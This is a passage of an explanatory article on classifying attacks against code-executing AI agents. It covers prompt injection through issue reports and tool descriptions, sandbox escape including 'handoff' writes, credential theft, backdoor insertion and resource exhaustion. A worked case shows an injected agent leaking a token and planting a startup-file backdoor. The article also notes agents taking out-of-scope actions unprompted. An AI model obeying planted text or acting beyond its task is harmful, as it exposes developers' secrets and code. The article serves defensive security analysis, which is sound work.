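# Taxonomies of attacks on AI agents that execute code

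## What a code-executing agent is and what it can reach

A code-executing agent is a language model that works in a loop with ordinary software, so that it can run code or commands and act on the results. Coding agents, such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, are code-executing agents that do software work. They often run on a developer's own computer, with access to the developer's files and passwords, and they read a lot of text written by strangers. An attacker who steers one can therefore act on the machine it runs on. Security researchers sort such attacks into classes to test for them, count them and choose defences. Five classes include many of these attacks: sandbox escape (code gets past the limits around it), data exfiltration (information reaches someone with no right to it), credential theft (an attacker obtains a key or password), resource exhaustion (an attack uses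 up computing power or money) and backdoor insertion (an attacker leaves a hidden way back in).

How an attack counts depends on what the agent could touch and on who could influence it. An ordinary job shows both.

### One bug fix, step by step

Suppose a customer reports that a web shop crashes whenever a name contains an accent. A developer opens a terminal in the project's folder and asks the agent to fix the bug.

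The developer's request goes first to the harness, the software that passes text to the model and carries out its tool calls. The harness puts the request into a longer prompt. In Codex, according to *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* by Bolin (2026), who helps build it, the prompt contains general instructions, a list of available tools, a description of the sandbox (the environment meant to limit what the agent's commands can reach), standing instructions from several files, the current folder and finally the developer's request. Each item has a role, and the roles rank from "system" at the top through "developer" and "user" to "assistant". The harness also reads its settings before any work starts. In Claude Code, some of those settings can come from files inside the project, so whoever wrote the project can influence how the agent behaves.

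The model answers with either a final message or a tool call, which is a structured request such as "run this command". The harness carries out the call, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. Bolin notes that one turn can include hundreds of tool calls. Each new prompt begins with the entire previous prompt, until the conversation grows so long that the harness replaces it with a shorter version. Text that enters the prompt during one call therefore normally stays there for later calls, so an attacker needs the agent to read a planted sentence only once.

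In the example, the first call fetches the bug report. This requires network access and often a token, a secret string that proves the developer's identity to the code-hosting service. The token may also give access to other repositories. The report goes into the prompt, and on a public project anyone with an account could have written it.

Next the agent searches the code, and it may be able to read files outside the project. Anthropic ships Claude Code with its command sandbox switched off. Even with the sandbox on, commands can by default read almost the entire computer, including credential files. Anthropic's *Securely deploying AI agents* lists secrets an agent might find: database passwords, plain-text Git passwords, cloud access keys, package-registry tokens and private keys. Many of these are in the home directory, but some are in the project folder itself, so even read-only access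 to source code can expose secrets.

The agent runs the project's tests to reproduce the crash. The command runs under the developer's account and inherits environment variables, which are named values that configure programs and often contain access tokens. The tests start other processes, whose code the model may never have read. An approval prompt shows the developer the command, which may do much more than its name suggests.

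If a library is missing, the agent installs it from a package registry, a public store of reusable code. Some packages run a script during installation, so a stranger's code can run on the machine without anyone manipulating the model beyond getting it to install a library.

Then the agent edits the faulty file. Write access is risky because some files are loaded or run automatically, including shell startup files, Git hooks (scripts that Git runs) and the agent's own settings. A command that could rewrite those settings could give the agent wider permissions in the next session. The Claude Code sandbox blocks such writes for that reason. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes a similar rule for Codex, which keeps its configuration folder and the project's Git folder read-only even when the rest of the workspace is writable. Finally, the agent commits the fix and may push it to the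 shared repository, using a token that lets it change the code that colleagues and customers run.

What an agent can reach depends on the product and its settings. Codex on a developer's machine runs commands without network access by default and lets them write only in the workspace. In the cloud version of Codex, OpenAI makes configured secrets available during setup and removes them before the agent starts work. The same planted text could fail in the cloud version and succeed on a laptop with no sandbox.

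### Why text can steer the agent

Prompt injection is the use of text to make a model do what the attacker wants instead of what its operator or user asked. In direct injection the attacker types that text into the model's input, while in indirect injection the attacker plants it in content that the agent will read later. *Not what you've signed up for* (2023) gave an early account of the indirect form and demonstrated it on Bing Chat and purpose-built applications. Indirect injection matters more for coding agents, because the person typing is usually the victim. *Prompt Injection Attacks on Agentic Coding Assistants* (Maloyan and Namiot, 2026) lists the carriers as issue reports, code comments, project documentation, web pages, and the descriptions of tools that reach the agent through the Model Context Protocol (MCP). MCP is a common standard for connecting agents to outside tools and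 data.

SQL injection, a similar problem in older software, happens when an attacker types database commands into a web form and the database runs them. Programmers can prevent it with a parameterised query, which fixes the command in advance so that the database engine cannot interpret the user's entry as a command, whatever it contains. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published in December 2025, David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, argues that language models offer no place to apply such a protection, because a model only predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from the tokens so far. Role labels and markers around untrusted text are more input to that prediction. Training can make a model weigh them heavily, which lowers the odds of a successful injection but does not create a boundary between instructions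 and data.

His claim concerns current models, and some researchers are trying to change the design. *ASIDE* (2025) proposes an architecture that rotates the embedding of every data token (the list of numbers that represents the token), so that data and instructions are represented differently from the first layer on. The training included no examples of attacks, so the effect of the new design can be measured separately from the effect of practice against known tricks.

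Labeling text as data more clearly would not fully solve the problem, because the agent's job can require it to follow directions in data. A bug report is data, but the developer has asked the agent to use it to reproduce the bug, check for the expected result, and find the relevant file. Some of the report's requests are legitimate and others may not be, and the agent cannot tell them apart from the label "data" alone.

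### The confused deputy

Security engineers called this kind of problem a "confused deputy" long before language models existed. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* describes a compiler at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Users could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output. The compiler also had permission to write in its own system directory, because it kept usage statistics there. The company's billing records were in the same directory. When one user named the billing file as the output file, the operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and the compiler overwrote the billing records.

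Hardy argued that the compiler held authority from two sources, the user and the system, and had no way to specify which one it was using for a given write. A confused deputy is a program in that position, which someone can get to use authority they don't have themselves. Hardy proposed using capabilities, single tokens that name a file and grant the right to use it. The user would give the compiler a capability for the output file, and the trick would fail because the user never had one for the billing file.

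OWASP's *Agentic AI* (2025), a threat guide from a non-profit that publishes software-security advice, describes a confused deputy as an agent with higher privileges than its user. A coding agent commonly has only the privileges of the developer using it, but it can still be a confused deputy because it has higher privileges than a stranger whose bug report it reads.

David C calls language models "inherently confusable" and concludes that designers should limit what a confused model can do. He repeats a rule from an online exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista, under which a model should have no more privileges than the person whose text it is processing. The rule is sound, but if applied strictly to the web shop, it would stop the agent from editing the code as soon as it had read the customer's report.

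### Isolation, and what each kind shares with the host

Rashidi (2026), in *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents*, distinguishes what someone persuades a model to decide from what happens when that decision reaches the operating system. The two can be confused when they occur in a single incident, but an injected instruction gains the attacker nothing if the machine blocks the action. Isolation addresses the second by restricting what a command can access while it runs, whereas an approval prompt determines whether the command runs at all.

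The main kinds differ in how they treat the kernel, the core of an operating system. The kernel controls files, memory and network connections, and programs use system calls to request access to them.

| Kind of isolation | What the agent's code has to itself | What it shares with the host |
|---|---|---|
| Operating-system process limits | A set of rules on files and network addresses | The kernel, and any host files the rules leave open |
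| Container | Its own view of files, processes and network | The kernel |
| User-space kernel | A substitute kernel that runs as an ordinary program | The host kernel, through a narrow set of calls |
| Small virtual machine | A complete kernel and virtual hardware | The physical processor and the hypervisor, the software that runs the machine |

Process limits and containers are fast and use few resources, but the confined code makes system calls to the same kernel that enforces its limits, so a flaw in that kernel can let the code escape. gVisor, an open-source user-space kernel, handles system calls itself and never passes one straight through to the host. Its developers say an attacker would have to exploit both their kernel and the host's, which share no code. Anthropic says gVisor adds almost no overhead to pure computation but can, in the worst cases, make programs that constantly open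 and close files 10 to 200 times slower. A virtual machine relies on the processor's built-in support for isolation. Firecracker, which runs very small virtual machines, can start one in under 125 milliseconds. Anthropic cautions that virtual machines are not automatically safer than gVisor, since much depends on the hypervisor and the code that emulates hardware devices.

None of these protects what the owner places inside the boundary, and gVisor's *Security Model* states that "a sandbox is not a substitute for a secure architecture." The agent can change the code if the project folder is writable. It can use a cloud key stored in the environment, and if the network is open, it can send the key elsewhere. An attacker also doesn't need to break out of the sandbox to attack a vulnerable service on the host that is reachable from inside.

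The sandbox may also cover less than users suppose. Claude Code's built-in sandbox covers shell commands, but its file tools and MCP servers run outside it. Bolin describes the same gap in Codex, where the sandbox covers the built-in shell tool but not MCP tools, which must enforce their own limits. To close this gap, Anthropic advises running the whole agent inside a container, a virtual machine or Anthropic's standalone sandbox program. Even then, the agent still sends the files it reads to the company that hosts the model.

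### Terms for describing an attack

Security engineers describe harm by which of three properties it damages. Confidentiality means only authorised people can learn a piece of information. Integrity means data and programs change only in authorised ways. Availability means authorised users can use a system when they need it. A stolen customer list is a loss of confidentiality, a hidden change to the payment code is a loss of integrity, and a process that fills the disk is a loss of availability. A sandbox escape damages none of the three by itself, but it can make all three kinds of loss possible.

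Four more terms are often confused. A weakness is a general type of mistake, and a vulnerability is an instance of it in a particular product. An attack technique is what the attacker does to exploit the vulnerability, and an effect is the harm that follows. Rashidi records a case that shows the differences. The weakness is code injection, number 94 in the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a public catalogue. The vulnerability, listed as CVE-2025-59536 in the public register of known flaws, is that Claude Code before version 1.0.111 could run a project's code before the user had agreed to trust the project. One technique for exploiting it is to get a developer to start Claude Code in a malicious project folder. The effect depends on what the code does, which might be to copy keys, delete files or install a backdoor.

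Broad weaknesses make poor labels for individual flaws. The confused deputy, for example, is listed as *CWE-441* in a catalogue run by MITRE, an American non-profit. MITRE permits the use of this entry for real vulnerabilities only in limited situations and after careful review. Nearly every indirect injection could carry the label, and a defender could not tell from it whether to rotate passwords or restore a backup.

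### What makes a taxonomy usable

OWASP divides threat analysis into four steps: describe the system, work out how it could fail, choose remedies, and check whether the result is good enough. A taxonomy mainly helps with the second step. It also helps in choosing remedies if the same defence works against all members of a class, and in checking the result if testers can measure each class separately. A taxonomy can also make findings comparable, since two teams that both report "exfiltration" need to have counted the same thing.

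A taxonomy first needs clear boundaries between its categories, and these are hard to draw. Maloyan and Namiot sort attacks along three dimensions: how the instructions arrive, what form they take and whether they spread. They point out that one attack may span several categories. That is fine when the categories belong to different dimensions, but overlap within a dimension is a problem. For example, they classify malicious tool descriptions as protocol attacks, separate from indirect injection, which they define as malicious instructions in external content. A tool description from an outside publisher is also external content, so a reader could put it in either category. The number of attack techniques is also uncertain, since the paper's abstract gives 42 and its introduction gives 31.

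A taxonomy has full coverage if every attack of the relevant kind fits into one of its classes. An "other" class technically guarantees this, but if it holds a large share of the attacks, the taxonomy has failed. Adding classes for awkward cases also makes it harder to keep boundaries clear, because each new class must be distinguished from similar ones.

The last requirement is that different people put the same attack in the same class. Researchers can test this by having two people classify the same cases independently. Raw agreement can look too high when a scheme has few classes, because people often agree by chance. A common measure, Cohen's kappa, corrects for this with the formula κ = (p − e) / (1 − e), where p is the share of cases on which the two people agree and e is the share expected by chance. If two analysts agree on 80 of 100 incidents and would be expected to agree on 40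 by chance, kappa is 0.4 / 0.6, or about 0.67. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

Rashidi assigns each of 39 papers to exactly one of 17 categories by its main mechanism, and publishes the assignments in a file that anyone can check and dispute. A program recounts the totals from that file to catch arithmetic errors. Checking whether other people understand the categories the same way would require a second person to sort the same papers.

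## How the five attack classes differ

Two analysts are more likely to put an attack in the same class if the class definition includes a rule for when the harm is complete. Suppose an agent asked to fix a bug reads a cloud key from a file and then stops. One analyst calls this credential theft, because the agent didn't need to open the file to fix the bug. The other calls it a failed attempt, because nobody outside the machine has the key. Both have read the log correctly and disagree only about when the theft is complete.

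*A Common Language for Computer Security Incidents* (Howard and Longstaff, 1998) addresses the same problem for the early internet, using incidents that organisations had reported to the CERT Coordination Center, an American response team. It defines an attack as a series of steps an attacker takes to reach an "unauthorized result". It lists five such results: increased access, disclosure of information, corruption of information, denial of service and theft of resources. A result is unauthorized if the system's owner or administrator has not approved it, so a hired tester who breaks out of a sandbox has not carried out an attack. Approval is harder to determine for a coding agent, because a developer who tells it to "fix this bug" approves some file reads and not others, and seldom specifies which.

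### Definitions side by side

The five classes used for code-executing agents roughly match those results. Sandbox escape is a form of increased access, and backdoor insertion is a form of corruption. Data exfiltration and credential theft are both forms of disclosure. Resource exhaustion includes denial of service and most theft of resources.

| | Sandbox escape | Data exfiltration | Credential theft | Resource exhaustion | Backdoor insertion |
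|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary crossed | From the sandbox to anything it should keep out of reach | From people with a right to the information to someone without one | From the secret's rightful holder to the attacker | From use within the owner's limits to use beyond them | From material the attacker controls to something that people or programs trust |
| Asset harmed | The isolation, and whatever lies beyond it | Source code, customer records or other information | A password, key or token, and whatever it unlocks | Processor time, memory, disk space, model tokens or money | Product code, settings, startup files or model weights |
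| Security property lost | None directly, but any of the three can follow | Confidentiality | Confidentiality at once, and others when the attacker uses the secret | Availability, or sometimes only money | Integrity at once, and others when the attacker uses the backdoor |
| What the attacker needs first | Code running in the sandbox, plus a flaw, a loose setting or a trusted outside program that uses its files | Access to the information and a way to send it | Access to the secret and a way to receive it | A way to start or prolong work, and weak limits | Write access to something that others will run or obey |
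| Moment the harm is complete | Code acts outside the intended limits | The information reaches an unauthorised person, or a place where one can read it | The attacker has the secret or can fetch it at will | Use passes the owner's limit, or legitimate work slows or stops | The hidden means is in place and would work |
| What a defender could observe | Unexpected processes, file changes or connections outside the sandbox | Unusual destinations, or private content in outgoing messages and code | Reads of credential files, and later logins from unfamiliar places | Rising processor load, token counts, disk use or bills | Unexplained changes to code or settings, though very little in model weights |

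Credential theft is hard to detect because the attacker nearly always copies the token, and the original still works for the developer. Howard and Longstaff call this "copy" and reserve "steal" for cases in which the owner loses the thing. An operating system can log which process opened a credential file, but Li and colleagues point out in *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) that reading an environment variable leaves no such trace. The first visible sign may be a login that the developer didn't make.

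The five classes don't cover every attack. An agent that wipes a database does serious harm without escaping, leaking, overspending or hiding anything. *AgentHazard* (2026), a benchmark of harmful behaviour by agents, has a separate category for destructive actions. Such cases are also hard to sort by the three security properties. *MalTool* (Hu, Jia and colleagues, 2026), a study of malicious tools for agents, lists file deletion as a loss of integrity and file encryption as a loss of availability, although the owner cannot use the file in either case. A plain description such as "deleted the database" is better than forcing the case into the nearest class.

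### A key is data that opens something else

Credential theft looks like a kind of exfiltration, because a stolen key is information that has reached the wrong person. AgentHazard and Li and colleagues both treat it that way, while Hu and colleagues give credentials their own category. Merging the two categories makes sense for someone who monitors outgoing traffic, because a key and a customer list can leave by the same route.

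It makes sense to separate data theft from credential theft because their consequences differ. A company cannot recall a leaked customer list, but it can cancel a leaked key, which makes the attacker's copy worthless. Until the key is cancelled, the damage can keep growing, and its extent depends entirely on what the key opens. A responder therefore needs to know whether the stolen data included a working secret. When a key leaves the machine, it makes sense to record the incident under both classes.

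An attacker can also benefit from a secret without seeing it. The agent already has the developer's token or can find it, so an injected instruction can get the agent to use the token to push code, for example, or to make thousands of calls to a paid service. Hu and colleagues call this credential abuse and separate it from credential harvesting, in which a malicious tool looks for secrets in a settings file. In their tests, harvesting succeeds once the tool has read the file, while abuse succeeds once the tool has logged in to a mock service with a key and made a request.

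Under the definitions in the table, abuse in place is not credential theft, because the attacker does not obtain the key. Its class depends on what the agent did with the key: resource exhaustion if it ran up a large bill, or backdoor insertion if it pushed a hidden flaw into the product. Hu and colleagues instead list all credential abuse under confidentiality. Changing the key would not reverse the charges or remove the flaw, but it is still a wise precaution when the logs are not enough to confirm that the key stayed on the machine.

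Whether reading a secret already counts as theft depends on who controls the program that reads it. In *Names Are Not Objects*, Commey (2026) tests a system for confining coding agents and assumes that the attacker controls the whole agent, including the model and any code it runs. He counts "disclosure" when that agent obtains a protected file and treats exfiltration as a separate goal. This is reasonable on his assumption, because the attacker already has whatever the agent reads. The same is true of a malicious tool whose author wrote the code that does the reading. An attacker who has only planted a sentence in a bug report sees nothing until the agent sends something out. The opening example of the cloud key is therefore a failed attempt if the attacker only planted text, and arguably a theft if the attacker's own program read the file.

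### When information has left

*Exfiltration* (2025), a glossary entry from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), quotes the American government's definition of the term as the "unauthorized transfer of information from a system". Most of the difficulty with this definition comes from the words "transfer" and "unauthorized".

Hu and colleagues include "local data exfiltration", in which a tool writes the user's prompt and a record of the agent's actions to a file on the same machine for later collection. This step prepares for exfiltration but does not yet meet the definition, because no data has left the machine. A defender who finds the file in time can still prevent the exfiltration. A study that counted this step as exfiltration would report a success rate higher than the rate at which outsiders received data.

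"Unauthorized" is harder to interpret. A transfer is unauthorized if the person who ends up with the information has no right to it, even if the policy allows the destination. Commey's definition of exfiltration, sending data to an endpoint that the policy does not allow, is therefore too narrow. His count of successful exfiltration rightly includes two attacks that sent an access key to an allowed endpoint, once in encoded form and once in two halves. An owner who allows connections to a code-hosting service has not approved the publication of keys there.

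By the same test, sending files to the company that hosts the agent's model is not exfiltration if the developer or employer has accepted that arrangement. If a contract forbids sharing a client's files this way, an agent that reads them has caused an unauthorised transfer, even though no attacker is involved.

### Escape without a broken sandbox

Attackers usually want an escape as a means to something else. In *SoK*, a review of attacks on AI agents, Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026) divide attackers' goals into enablers, which expand what the attacker can do, and outcomes, which cause the damage. Exfiltration, resource abuse and fraud are outcomes. Privilege escalation, which they describe as including the step from text input to running code on the host, is an enabler. So is persistence, which includes planting backdoors. Integrity subversion, meaning wrong or forbidden behaviour, can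 be either, depending on whether the attacker needed it for something else.

An escape that causes no further harm is still worth recording, because another attacker may use the same gap. Some testers count an attack only if it crosses a security boundary. Rashidi notes that when the hacking contest Pwn2Own added a category for coding agents in 2026, its rules excluded manipulated model output that crossed no such boundary.

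An escape must cross a sandbox's limits, so an attack on an agent with no sandbox is not an escape, however bad the result. The classification is less obvious when a sandbox exists but has loose rules. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) describes sandboxing as protection for the boundary between tool execution and the host's protected resources, and its host-side tests include collecting secrets from environment variables and credential stores. By that standard, an agent that reads the developer's private key has crossed the boundary. But some products permit such reads by default, and in those cases the sandbox is working as configured. "Credential access through an over-broad setting" is then a better description, because calling the read an escape would send engineers looking for a sandbox flaw that does not exist.

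A file can also cross the boundary after the agent has finished. The agent writes a file in the project folder, which the sandbox permits, and a trusted program outside the sandbox, such as the developer's editor, later runs or acts on it. Commey calls this a handoff. He says most escapes in a published series of seven worked this way, without breaking the sandbox.

He also built eight handoffs into a suite of 74 scripted attacks and ran the suite against several defences. One defence combined a list of permitted tools with a command sandbox modelled on those in deployed agents. Programs in this sandbox had no network access and could write only to the project folder and a temporary directory. This defence stopped 18 of the 74 attacks but none of the handoffs. To judge whether a handoff had succeeded, the test program in three cases acted as the developer and ran the planted material outside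 the sandbox. In the other five, it checked only that the file an editor or another agent would load contained the attacker's content, because running it would have required an interactive editor.

It makes sense to count a handoff as an escape, because the owner installed the sandbox to stop the agent's code from running with the developer's full rights, and after a handoff it does. It also makes sense to name the mechanism, so that nobody confuses handoffs with kernel flaws. In a handoff, the sandbox enforces every rule it has, and the repair is to protect certain files or confine the program that runs them, whereas a kernel flaw needs a patch. The escape is complete when the outside program runs the file. Before then, the planted file already meets the definition of a backdoor, because it is a hidden means of later misbehaviour. The five handoffs that Commey checked without running were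 at this stage.

Sandbox escape has received little study, even though it makes the attack classes harder to define. *On Understanding, Identifying, and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in Agentic Large Language Models* (Hossain, Hossain and Ansari, 2026) reviewed 85 papers from 2023 to 2025. Tool misuse, code injection and sandbox escape together accounted for four of them (4.7%).

### Backdoors in code, settings and model weights

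NIST, the American standards institute, defines a *backdoor* in its glossary as either an undocumented way of gaining access to a computer system or a malicious program that listens for commands on a network port. Neither definition fits a hidden line in a web shop's payment code that approves any order with a certain voucher name, because that line doesn't give anyone access to a computer.

Thomas and Francillon, in *Backdoors*, complain that writers use the term "backdoor" without a rigorous definition. Thomas (2018), in *Backdoor detection systems for embedded devices*, proposes that a system contains a backdoor when someone has intentionally included a way to trigger functionality that subverts the system's expected security. The voucher trick meets this definition, as does a model trained to write unsafe code when its input contains a particular phrase.

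A backdoor differs from an ordinary vulnerability in that someone introduced it intentionally. The same missing check could be either, and it may be impossible to tell which from the code alone. Agents complicate this distinction because an agent may have no intentions of its own. The missing check is a backdoor if an attacker planted text to make the agent omit it, and a vulnerability if the model simply wrote poor code. An investigator who cannot determine the cause should record "unexplained flaw" and leave the class open.

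A backdoor's location determines whom it harms and how it can be removed. A backdoor in product code reaches colleagues and customers with the next release, and removing it means correcting the code and replacing every shipped copy. A backdoor in a startup file or in the agent's settings mainly threatens the developer's machine, but it can survive a complete clean-up of the project because it may be outside the project folder. A backdoor in model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training, is present wherever people use that model, and reinstalling the agent with the same weights would restore it. An attacker who reaches a developer's machine through a bug report can seldom change the weights of a model that runs on a vendor's servers.

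Some changes resemble backdoors but aren't. *CARI* (2026), a study of attacks on coding agents through the output of programs they run, groups four kinds of tampering under "development-state manipulation": installing dependencies, deleting the execution history, changing permissions and inserting an SSH key, which permits remote login. The inserted key is a backdoor. Deleting the history hides evidence but gives the attacker no way back in. An installed dependency or a changed permission may or may not be a backdoor, depending on what it allows later. Hu and colleagues likewise count downloading an attacker's program as a completed violation of integrity, even if nothing has run it. Such a program is just an unwanted file until something is set to run it, which makes it a backdoor.

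### Exhaustion and the need for a limit

Exhaustion is a matter of degree, while attacks in the other four classes are completed by an event, such as a message being sent or a file being changed. A long test run looks the same as an endless loop for the first ten minutes, and a heavy build can legitimately occupy every processor core. Hu and colleagues therefore set thresholds in advance. They count a tool as having hijacked the processor if utilisation passes one value, and as having caused a delay if its response time passes another. Any threshold is partly arbitrary, but without one an analyst can only say that the job seemed to use a lot of resources.

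With agents, an attacker can also use up resources without running a demanding program. *CARI* describes an attack that manipulates the agent's condition for deciding it has finished, so that it keeps reasoning, calling tools and checking its work. Even if each call is cheap, the final bill may be large. Dehghantanha and Homayoun call attacks that run up costs "denial of cash". It can be hard to say which security property such an attack violates, because the developer may lose only money and still be able to use the agent and every file.

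Howard and Longstaff distinguish denial of service, which deliberately degrades a resource, from theft of resources, which is unauthorised use of one. An attacker who uses a graphics processor without permission at night may not slow anyone down. If the owner pays for the time or has set a limit on it, the attack belongs under resource exhaustion. If the machine is idle and its use is neither metered nor limited, "unauthorised use" is more accurate.

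### Five fields in place of one label

Howard and Longstaff rejected single lists of attack types because real attackers combine methods, so one attack fits several entries and people classify it differently. They instead described an attack as a chain of seven parts, in which an attacker uses a tool to exploit a vulnerability, performs an action on a target, and achieves an unauthorised result in pursuit of an objective. Research on agents has also moved towards separating the parts of an attack. *Breaking Agent Backbones* (Bazinska, Mathys and colleagues, 2025) records how the attack reached the model separately from what it was for, and AgentHazard separates the unsafe outcome from the strategy that produced it.

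Five fields are enough for most attacks on code-executing agents:

- **Attacker:** who is behind the attack, if anyone.
- **Entry route:** how that person's influence reached the agent.
- **Mechanism:** what made the step work, such as an injected instruction, a software flaw or a loose setting.
- **Boundary crossed:** which limit on access, trust or spending failed.
- **Effect:** the harm done, in one or more of the five classes or in plain words.

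This taxonomy combines the older chain's tool, vulnerability and action into the mechanism. It adds the entry route because the attacker now usually acts through an agent that somebody else is running. It omits the objective because investigators can often establish what happened without learning why.

The attacker field needs at least four values. An outsider can only put text where the agent may read it. A tool publisher can also supply code that runs with the agent's access to files, and Maloyan and Namiot rank publishers above content injectors. A malicious user types instructions directly, and the victim is the company that operates the agent or its other customers. On a hosted service, one customer's session might read or alter another's data.

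The last value is "none", for an agent that does harm without any outside attacker. Howard and Longstaff's scheme does not cover this case. In it, people attack computers, an attack is intentional by definition, and "autonomous agent" means a virus or worm that somebody uses as a tool. But the case is common enough to include. In one measurement Rashidi reports, agents took benign but out-of-scope actions at rates of up to 17.1% under realistic prompting. If such an action publishes a private key, the owner has to cancel the key just as after an attack. The same record can hold both kinds of event, but anyone who counts attacks should count the entries with no attacker separately.

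### A poisoned issue report, classified step by step

Suppose a stranger files an issue about a crash in a web shop and hides a request to AI agents in the text. The developer asks an agent to fix the crash. The sandbox lets commands read the home directory and is supposed to keep all writes inside the project folder, but a flaw allows some writes outside it. At every step, the attacker is an outsider and the entry route is the issue report, while the other three fields change.

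| Step | Mechanism | Boundary crossed | Effect and class |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent reads the issue and follows the concealed request | Indirect prompt injection | Between a stranger's text and the developer's instructions | The attacker steers the agent; no class applies yet |
| The agent reads an access token from the home directory | A file read that the sandbox permits | None in the sandbox, though the task gave no reason for the read | The token is in the prompt; preparation for credential theft |
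| The agent puts the token in a public pull request, a proposed change to the code | Normal use of the code-hosting service | Between the developer's machine and the public | Anyone can copy the token; data exfiltration and credential theft |
| The agent adds a hidden command to a shell startup file | A write through the gap in the sandbox | Between the project folder and the rest of the developer's account | The command will run later; sandbox escape and backdoor insertion |
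| The developer opens a new terminal | The shell runs its startup file automatically | Between the attacker's command and the developer's full rights | The attacker uses the backdoor; the class depends on what the command does |

The pull request completes the theft, even though nobody can tell whether the stranger has looked at it, because the stranger can now fetch the secret at will. Waiting for proof would only give an attacker more time. Blocking unknown network addresses would not have helped, because the agent needed the code-hosting service for its work.

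Small changes in the set-up alter the classification. Without a sandbox, the write to the startup file would still be backdoor insertion but not an escape. If the planted file were instead an editor setting inside the project folder, the sandbox would have allowed the write, and the escape would happen only when the developer's editor applied the setting. If the agent had used the token to change another repository instead of publishing the token, there would be no credential theft.

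Suppose the company files the whole case as "data exfiltration". The response team deletes the pull request and checks what else it contained, but the token and the startup file still work. If the company files it as "credential theft", the team cancels the token and issues a new one, which the command in the startup file might then collect. If the company files it as "backdoor insertion", the team cleans the startup file, but a stranger still has the old token, which remains valid. The label "prompt injection" describes only how the attacker got in.

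Giving each incident a single label also distorts counts. Howard and Longstaff treat an incident as a group of related attacks, so the poisoned issue is one incident that includes four of the five classes. A yearly table that allows one class per incident would omit three of them, and which three would depend on who classified the incident. If the table allowed several classes per incident, the class counts would add up to more than the number of incidents, which is harmless as long as its author explains this.

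The same difficulty affects experiments that report an attack success rate. If the agent reads the token in 60 of 100 trials of the poisoned issue, publishes it in 30 and changes the startup file in 10, the success rate is 60%, 30% or 10%, depending on which step the experimenter chose as the goal. Bazinska and colleagues suggest breaking a multi-step attack into a chain of "threat snapshots", each covering a single call to the model and scored separately.

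## Catalogues drawn up by expert groups and literature reviews

OWASP, NIST and Microsoft publish catalogues that sort attacks mainly by technique or by the part of the system that the attacker exploits, so one effect often falls under several entries. For example, none has an entry named "credential theft", which a developer might look up after discovering that an attacker has stolen a token through a coding agent. Two literature reviews from 2026 use other arrangements.

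### Seventeen threats from six questions

Version 1.1 of OWASP's threat guide, dated December 2025, lists 17 threats, numbered T1 to T17. It covers only threats that agents create or change, while other OWASP guides cover the problems of ordinary web applications and language models. The compilers started from a reference design of an agent, with its model, tools, memory and supporting services, and looked for ways to attack each part. They decided against an established method such as STRIDE, an older checklist of security threats, partly because they thought such methods put newcomers off.

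Users of the guide answer six questions about their agent, and each "yes" adds threats to their list. In the table, RCE (remote code execution) means that an attacker runs code on someone else's machine.

| Question about the agent | Threats that a "yes" adds |
|---|---|
| Does it decide for itself which steps to take? | T6 Intent Breaking and Goal Manipulation, T7 Misaligned and Deceptive Behaviours, T8 Repudiation and Untraceability |
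| Does it rely on stored memory? | T1 Memory Poisoning, T5 Cascading Hallucination Attacks |
| Does it act through tools, system commands or outside services? | T2 Tool Misuse, T3 Privilege Compromise, T4 Resource Overload, T11 Unexpected RCE and Code Attacks, T16 Insecure Inter-Agent Protocol Abuse, T17 Supply Chain Compromise |
| Does it rely on authentication? | T9 Identity Spoofing and Impersonation |
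| Does it need people in order to work? | T10 Overwhelming Human in the Loop, T15 Human Manipulation |
| Does it involve several interacting agents? | T12 Agent Communication Poisoning, T13 Rogue Agents, T14 Human Attacks on Multi-Agent Systems |

The agent that fixes the web shop's bug chooses its own steps, runs commands, logs in with a token and asks a developer for approval. Even if it has no stored memory and works without other agents, 12 of the 17 threats apply to it, so the questions narrow the list much less for a coding agent than for a simple chatbot. The questions suit designers, who know how their agent works before an attack, but an investigator often starts with the effect, such as a strange login, and has to work back to the cause.

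Resource exhaustion is the only one of the five classes with a threat of its own. T4 covers attacks on an agent's computing power, memory and services, and its examples include running up a large bill for calls to outside services. Attacks with the same effect also appear elsewhere in the guide, and a count of T4 cases alone would miss them. Trapping an agent in endless self-analysis comes under T6, and floods of tasks come under T13 if rogue agents send them or T14 if people do.

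T11 seems the closest match for attacks on code-executing agents, but it is defined by a mechanism, and its three scenarios have different effects: a generated script extracts secrets and turns off logging, another script contains a backdoor, and an email agent leaks messages. Its boundary with T2 is also unclear. T2 covers misuse of tools within the permissions an agent already has, but one of its scenarios, in which an injected instruction makes the agent run a malicious command in its shell, would fit T11 just as well.

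T3 covers mismanaged permissions, such as temporary administrator rights that an attacker keeps. A sandbox escape fits there if a loose permission caused it, but fits poorly if a kernel flaw did. T17 covers tampering with the models, libraries, tools and updates that go into an agent. It describes an entry route, which an attacker could use to cause any of the five effects.

Credential theft falls partly under T9, which includes the theft of an agent's own long-term identity. In one scenario, an attacker finds an agent's access token in badly configured cloud storage and uses it to log in to other company systems. T9 covers coding agents less clearly when they use the developer's token instead of having their own identity, as they often do. Data exfiltration is not listed as a separate threat but appears in the descriptions or examples of T2, T3, T6, T11 and T13.

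The guide's most serious gap for coding agents is probably its omission of sandbox escape. It recommends running tools in a sandbox with limits on system calls and resetting the sandbox after each use, but none of its 17 threats describes a sandbox that fails. A design team could work through all six questions without considering whether its main containment measure would hold.

Some of the definitions also conflict. OWASP describes T7 in one place as harm that arises without direct malicious input, and in another as the result of attackers exploiting prompt injection or a model's tendency to get around constraints. An analyst therefore cannot use T7 to count separately the harm that involves no attacker. Before the threat table, OWASP states that it has added no new supply-chain threat, but the table, a few pages later, includes one, T17. These passages look like leftovers from an earlier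 version, so anyone who cites the guide should give the version number and rely on the threat table.

### The Top 10 for agents

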